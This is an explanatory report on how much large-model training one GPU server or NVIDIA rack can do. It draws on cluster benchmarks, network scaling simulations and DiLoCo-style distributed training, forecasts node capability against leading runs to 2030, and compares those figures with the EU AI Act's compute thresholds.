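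SAKURAONE is a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s connected by Ethernet. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports results from the MLPerf test for GPT-3 on this cluster. Training took 105 minutes on 32 nodes, 58 on 64, and 42 on 96, so tripling the nodes made training 2.5 times as fast. The paper calculates utilisation against the 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. Each GPU's actual speed was 710 to 815 TFLOP/s, about twice that of a GPU in the Llama 3 run.

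The usual layout worked well in a profiled run on 32 nodes. Communication took 16% of the step, and nearly three quarters of that communication overlapped with computing. Pipeline transfers accounted for 91% of the time spent in communication operations, while the tensor-parallel exchanges, which stayed on NVLink, took 5%. In a separate production job on 64 nodes, each GPU moved an average of 502 GB/s over NVLink at a moment when the busiest network port carried 23 GB/s, less than a quarter of its rating. The network readings are averages over a minute, so short bursts may have been much faster.

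Konishi and colleagues also recorded every job in a project to adapt 70B-class models to Japanese medicine. Single-node jobs were 77% of the total but used only 1.8% of the GPU time, while the 3.3% of jobs that ran on 17 or more nodes used 73%. Most jobs on such a cluster fit on one node, but a few long training runs use most of the GPU time.

**Rack-scale systems.** In NVIDIA's Megatron Core benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 racks, each group of 64 GPUs that shared a set of experts spanned 16 nodes but exchanged data within the group over NVLink. The GPUs reached about 42% of their peak 16-bit throughput. This was a speed test, and complete training runs on racks remain poorly documented.

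Not every model reaches 40%. Meta (2026) reports that its main model for recommending advertisements trains at 20 to 25% utilisation on several thousand of the latest GPUs, after its engineers doubled the efficiency within a year. The model combines parts of a language model and a recommendation system, and Meta found that its training differs from typical language-model workloads.

### When the network becomes the limit

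In the worked example, network traffic takes 0.18 seconds of a ten-second step, so a network half as fast would hardly slow the run. This margin shrinks as the run uses more GPUs. If the batch stays the same, doubling the number of GPUs halves the computing time per step, but each GPU still sends about the same amount of gradient data. When the exchange overlaps with computation, it doesn't lengthen the step until it takes longer than the computation. Beyond that point, any further delay in the exchange lengthens the step by the same amount.

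In *RAPID-LLM*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2025) found such a threshold in simulations of training Llama 3.1 405B on 128 to 4,096 A100s. They compared a network with 400 GB/s per eight-GPU server to an older one with 200 GB/s, and searched for the best layout at each GPU count. On the faster network, speed rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 4,096. The older network matched it up to 2,048 GPUs, but at 4,096 its best layout took 1.64 times as long. Layouts with many data-parallel copies and short pipelines slowed first.

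These numbers depend on the setup. The batch was 64 sequences of about 33,000 tokens, or 2 million tokens, an eighth of what Meta used. A larger batch would put more computing between gradient exchanges and raise the threshold, in GPUs. Faster GPUs would lower it because they would reach each exchange sooner. An H100, for example, has about three times the peak 16-bit speed of an A100. The simulator's errors averaged about 10% against published measurements, which is small beside a 64% slowdown, but the tests covered at most 3,072 GPUs.

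Large networks also have slower links between some groups of nodes. In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, GPUs could communicate at full speed within groups of up to 3,072, but the links between groups had a seventh of the bandwidth, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta designed its job scheduler and layouts to keep traffic inside the groups. On SAKURAONE, going from 32 to 64 nodes spread the run across two such groups, and communication rose from 16% to 19% of the step time.

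For smaller runs, using more than one node matters more than how far apart the nodes are. Raffi and colleagues ran their benchmark on four European supercomputers, whose nodes have four or eight GPUs. Communication took 30% to more than 60% of the time on only a few supercomputer nodes, compared with less than about 10% on a DGX A100. When a job ran alone, placing its nodes close together or far apart made little difference to how well it scaled, because the network links were already the bottleneck.

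The losses depended on the layout. Combining pipeline parallelism with tensor or expert parallelism mostly kept efficiency at 80 to 95%, but it fell to about 75% on JUPITER, the fastest of the four machines. Plain data parallelism lost 10 to 30 percentage points with each doubling and sometimes ran at less than half the ideal speed on 64 GPUs. A large language model would do better, because the data-parallel test used a small image model that does little computing per byte of gradients. As in the rack tests, the shares of time spent communicating are probably too high.

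A weakened link can slow training more than a failed one. Karfakis and colleagues simulated Llama 3.1 70B on 96 A100s and weakened one link at a time among those carrying tensor- and context-parallel traffic. Losing a quarter of a link's bandwidth slowed training by at most 1.8% on average, depending on the layout. Losing three quarters slowed it by up to 35%, compared with up to 9% when the link failed completely. The simulated network routed traffic around failed links but kept sending it over weakened ones.

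With a badly degraded link, the layout that was fastest on healthy hardware became about 5% slower than one with a longer pipeline and smaller tensor-parallel groups. A developer on an unreliable network might therefore choose a layout that is slightly slower when every link is healthy.

### Synchronising every few hundred steps

All of these runs combine their gradients after every step. Some methods let data-parallel copies of a model combine their updates less often. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each copy trains separately on its own text for several hundred steps. The copies then average the changes in their weights since the last exchange, and a second optimizer applies the average to the weights they last shared. All copies continue from the result.

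Synchronising less often saves a lot of time when connections are slow. Suppose the 16 copies of the 70B model sat in different buildings, each with a 10 Gb/s connection to the others. Combining the full 140 GB of gradients with the ring method would take about 210 seconds, which would be impractical after every ten-second step. If the copies synchronised once every 500 steps, they would spend 210 seconds exchanging data after about 83 minutes of training, adding about 4% to the training time.

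In DeepMind's first experiments, eight copies of a model that synchronised every 500 steps matched ordinary training, but the largest model had only 400 million parameters. In late 2024 Prime Intellect used the method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens, with up to 14 eight-GPU nodes on three continents. The company reported that 83 to 96% of compute time was useful, but that is relative to what the same nodes achieved without the long-distance exchange, so it can't be compared with the utilisation figures above.

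In the INTELLECT-1 run, each node held a complete copy of the 10B model. The training state takes 160 GB, a quarter of the memory on eight H100s, but one such node would need about seven months to train on a trillion tokens at 40% utilisation. To finish sooner, the run used 14 nodes that trained separately and occasionally exchanged weights over the internet.

Google researchers refined the method in 2025. One version synchronises part of the weights at a time while training continues, which spreads out the traffic and lowers the peak bandwidth. A scaling study found that the method performed better relative to ordinary training as models grew.

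A run using the method may need more text to reach the same quality, because the copies drift apart between synchronisations, and averaging them recovers less of the progress when there are many copies or long gaps. Each copy must also store the weights from the last synchronisation and the second optimizer's running average. At 32-bit precision, these add 8 bytes per parameter, or 560 GB for a 70B model, but they can stay in host memory because training only needs them at each synchronisation.

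DiLoCo also doesn't reduce the communication needed for tensor or expert parallelism, which has to finish before the next layer can start. Each copy of the model therefore still needs enough closely connected GPUs to hold all of it. A developer could train a 10B model on scattered eight-GPU servers, but a trillion-parameter model would need at least a full Vera Rubin rack at each site.

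## Forecasting where the one-node limit will be

A forecast for 2030 has to account for two trends. Nodes get faster every year, so one machine can finish more training. But leading developers' training runs are growing even faster, so one machine can do a shrinking share of a leading run.

### How much faster nodes have become

Vendors quote their headline speeds at lower precision with almost every generation, so to compare machines over a decade, the table uses a single format, 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, in petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s). TechSpot lists 170 TFLOP/s for the DGX-1 with V100s, but that is the peak of the original 2016 machine, which had the older P100.

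| Year | Eight-GPU server | Peak (PFLOP/s) | Largest NVIDIA domain on sale | Peak (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | DGX-1 | 0.17 | same server | 0.17 |
| 2020 | DGX A100 | 2.5 | 16 A100s | 5.0 |
| 2022 | DGX H100 | 7.9 | same server | 7.9 |
| 2024 | HGX B200 | 18 | GB200 NVL72 | 180 |
| 2026 | HGX Rubin | 32 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | 288 |

From the DGX-1 to the Blackwell server, peak speed grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Growth then slowed to a factor of 1.3 a year, so the next 1.8-fold increase, to Rubin, took two years. The average from the H100 to Rubin is a factor of 1.4 a year.

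The peak compute of the largest domain grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year over the decade, but mostly in one step. The GB200 rack had 23 times the peak compute of an eight-GPU H100 server, because it had nine times as many GPUs and each was about 2.5 times as fast. From the 2024 rack to the 2026 rack, peak compute grew by a factor of only 1.6.

NVIDIA's recent gains are larger at low precision. An eight-GPU Rubin server peaks at 140 PFLOP/s in 8-bit training, 3.9 times the Blackwell figure. NVIDIA projects that pretraining a DeepSeek model will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as B200s, about what that ratio implies. Real runs reach a smaller share of the 8-bit peak than of the 16-bit peak, and DeepSeek-V3 reached under 20% of its 8-bit peak. At 20%, the Rubin server would sustain 28 PFLOP/s, about twice 40% of its 16-bit peak. The estimates below use the 16-bit figure, so they may be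 too low by a factor of about two for a developer who trains in 8 bits.

### How much larger leading runs have become

According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range: four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

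These figures are uncertain because many developers don't disclose their compute. Epoch AI looks for undisclosed large runs by checking which models score as well as models known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and then estimates the compute used to train them.

Epoch AI attributes the growth to more chips working in parallel, longer runs, and better chips. Only better chips also speed up a single node, so the other two are why a node falls behind.

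The next table shows the fraction of a leading run that one machine of the same period could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Leading run | Compute (FLOP) | One eight-GPU node | One NVIDIA domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1/41 | 1/20 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 1/810 | 1/810 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1/8,900 | 1/890 |

The node's share fell by a factor of almost three a year. The domain's share hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, because the move from eight GPUs to 72 happened to match the growth in training compute over those two years. NVIDIA would have to keep enlarging the domain to hold its share steady.

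Both machines have become much faster at a training run of fixed size. GPT-3's training compute would take a DGX A100 ten years, an eight-GPU Rubin server about nine months and a Rubin rack a month. GPT-4's would still take the rack five and a half years. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could do that many in a month.

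### Two growth rates and four machines in 2030

From the H100 to Rubin, the 16-bit speed of one GPU rose fourfold in four years. If it rises fourfold again by 2030, one GPU will peak at about 16 PFLOP/s and an eight-GPU server at about 128 PFLOP/s.

The size of the domain is less certain because the 144-GPU Kyber rack has reportedly been delayed. NVIDIA could be selling an eight-rack domain of 1,152 GPUs well before 2030 if the larger racks arrive on time, but the limit will stay at 72 GPUs if they never work.

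If the leading run's training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, the rate Epoch AI reports, it would reach 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2030. If it grows only 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for the computing power of newly sold AI chips, it would reach 4.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

| Machine in 2030 | FLOP in 90 days | Share of a leading run, 2.5× growth | Share of a leading run, 5× growth |
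|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU node | 4.0 × 10²³ | 1/120,000 | 1/3,900,000 |
| 72-GPU domain | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1/14,000 | 1/440,000 |
| 144-GPU domain | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 1/6,800 | 1/220,000 |
| 1,152-GPU domain | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 1/850 | 1/27,000 |

One domain will keep its 2025 share only if NVIDIA delivers the 1,152-GPU system and leading runs grow at the slower rate. This also assumes that 1,152 GPUs reach the same 40% as eight, which is optimistic because waiting times grow with domain size.

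Doubling the size of a rack offsets 5.2 months of growth at the fivefold rate, or nine months at the slower one. A one-year delay to the 144-GPU rack therefore matters a lot to buyers but barely changes how one rack compares with a leading run.

The fivefold case looks too fast. Doing 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation would take the equivalent of about 500 million H100s. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Training for a whole year in 8-bit precision would cut the requirement to roughly 60 million, or 17 Hyperions. Epoch AI writes that its trends "appear set to continue through 2030", but its own work contains reasons for doubt:

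- **Supply.** Epoch AI expects that the top developers may hold a much larger share of the world's AI chips within a few years, and then they could grow only about as fast as chip production.
- **Duration.** Longer runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, according to Epoch AI. By the estimate in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs lengthen 1.4 times a year and would last a full year around 2029, with a 90% range from 2026 to 2036. It considers longer runs unlikely.

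Growth in training compute may also have slowed already. With fivefold annual growth, the largest run should have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, but Grok 4 was still the largest known run. Developers may not have disclosed a larger one.

### A 2021 forecast that capped the node at 16 GPUs

Lamy-Poirier (2021), in *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism*, tried to estimate the largest model that could be trained in a month or a year with an unlimited budget. The answer depended on how many GPUs could share one fast interconnect.

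His argument starts with the critical batch size, the point beyond which adding more text to a batch no longer reduces the number of steps. A run can give each sequence in the batch to a different group of GPUs, but it can't usefully add more sequences than the critical batch holds. Any further speedup has to come from tensor parallelism within each group, which needs NVLink, and in 2021 NVLink joined at most 16 GPUs. So the largest useful number of GPUs is

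sequences in the critical batch × GPUs in one fast domain.

Meta's layout for Llama 3 followed the same logic.

Lamy-Poirier applied this to a model with 1.26 trillion parameters and a critical batch of about 2,400 sequences. Training could use 38,640 A100s and finish in 6.8 days. Larger models take longer because each sequence needs more arithmetic while the number of usable GPUs barely rises. He estimated that the largest model that could be trained in a month would have about 4.5 trillion parameters, and in a year, 50 trillion. With no cap on the size of a node, these limits rose to 40 trillion and 900 trillion. He left out inefficiencies in the GPU's own calculations and warned that the times were probably too short.

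The 16-GPU cap did not last, as hosts went back to eight GPUs and NVLink domains grew to 72. Lamy-Poirier had seen that 16 was a design choice and suggested that larger domains should be possible. Under his assumptions, training time rises roughly with the 1.2 power of model size. With the same A100s, groups of eight would therefore lower the one-month limit from 4.5 trillion parameters to about 2.5 trillion, and groups of 72 would raise it to about 16 trillion.

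His assumption about training tokens caused a larger error than his node cap. He assumed the 1.26-trillion-parameter model would train on about 620 billion tokens, or half a token per parameter, in line with the scaling research of the time. A year later, the Chinchilla paper pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, 41 times as many. Training on that much text would take about nine months instead of 6.8 days. With 16-GPU nodes, the one-month limit would fall from 4.5 trillion parameters to roughly 0.4 trillion. The token count therefore made the forecast too high by a factor of about twelve, while the node cap made it too low by a factor of three or four.

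His broader claim has held up. He found that time, rather than memory, limits large pretraining runs, as it did for Llama 3 405B.

### Legal thresholds as a yardstick

The European Union's AI Act classifies models partly by training compute, which gives two fixed thresholds to compare a machine against. The times below again assume 40% of the 16-bit peak.

| Machine | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
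|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 1 year | 100 years |
| Eight B300s | 161 days | 44 years |
| Eight Rubin GPUs | 90 days | 25 years |
| Blackwell Ultra rack (GB300 NVL72) | 16 days | 4.4 years |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 10 days | 2.8 years |

The lower mark comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. An eight-GPU Rubin server is the first eight-GPU server that could exceed 10²³ FLOP in three months.

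The Commission derived the figure from eight existing models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters that took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. It had proposed a lower number but raised it because the examples below 10²³ were research models from non-commercial groups. The largest total is for a 1B language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which would have been more than five years on one eight-GPU server.

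The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer may argue in its notification that the model doesn't belong in this class. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission can fine violators up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

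The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to address delays in putting it into practice, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page keeps the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, although the Commission must change it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold, by the start of 2027.

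If the threshold doesn't change, the single 1,152-GPU domain in the 2030 scenario could cross it in 16 days, the same time a Blackwell Ultra rack now takes to reach 10²³ operations. An eight-GPU server in 2030 would still need about six years.

Under the Commission's counting rules, developers count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so training in faster 8-bit arithmetic reaches a threshold sooner. At the 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU that NVIDIA has reported for DeepSeek-V3, the Blackwell Ultra rack would reach 10²⁵ operations in 2.7 years instead of 4.4. Developers may leave out activation recomputation, which then takes time without adding to the total.

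A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If the company can't know or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Eight H100s would take four months to reach the lower threshold and 33 years to reach the higher one, so fine-tuning a leading model on a single node will practically never trigger those duties.

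### What could move the limit

Better training methods let one node handle more training runs. Magic says one recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with half of GPT-3's compute. That run would take about five months on an eight-GPU Rubin server, if the model fitted, and 16 days on a Rubin rack. Raw compute is also a weak guide to quality. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4's pretraining used more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had.

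Developers find such improvements through experiments that use a lot of compute. A person with one node benefits only if somebody publishes the method. The EU's totals also exclude experiments that only teach the researchers something, so a model's official compute can be far below the compute used to learn how to train it.

Distillation has a similar effect. A small student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher model and can reach a higher quality than its own training compute would otherwise allow. Under the Commission's rules, the student's developer does not have to count the compute that trained the teacher. If the developer generates private training text for a model near the systemic-risk threshold, the compute used to generate it does count, even for text that is discarded, so a developer who keeps the best ten of 100 samples must count the compute for all 100.

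Training on more text per parameter, by contrast, makes a run harder to finish on one node. GPT-3 trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. One of the Commission's eight examples has 600 million parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. Its training state takes about 10 GB, which fits on a good consumer graphics card, but the run would take an eight-GPU Rubin server nearly four months. If developers of small models keep adding text at this rate, hardware whose performance doubles every two years won't catch up.

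Reinforcement learning makes runs longer, but it also makes them less dependent on a fast interconnect. The GPUs that generate answers need a copy of the model but don't take part in the gradient exchange, so they can send back finished text and collect new weights from time to time. A 70B model has 140 GB of weights, which take about two minutes to send over a 10 Gb/s connection. If a server generates answers for an hour between updates, the transfer adds about 3% to the time. A developer could keep the weight updates on one node and rent servers for generating answers wherever they are cheap, as long as the model can learn from answers that a slightly older version wrote. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo also let the training itself run over slower connections, though they need some extra training text.

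The limit also depends on how long a developer is willing to train. A one-year run gets four times as much computation from the same node as a 90-day run, about the same gain as moving from the H100 to Rubin.

### What node size cannot predict

The standard server has had eight GPUs for most of the past decade, but its 16-bit speed has risen 190-fold, so a forecast based only on the number of GPUs in a host would have missed all of that growth.

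The number of GPUs per host can even suggest a change in the wrong direction. NVIDIA's racks use four-GPU hosts, but reading that as a smaller limit would repeat Lamy-Poirier's problem in reverse. He treated the host and the fast domain as the same thing when they were about to separate. A large fast domain doesn't guarantee speed either, since dense models gain little from it.

Node size is also a poor guide to the largest run anyone can do, which depends on how many nodes a developer can buy, power and connect. It doesn't show how capable a model trained on one node will be, or which rules will apply to it. The European Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks, and it can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk.
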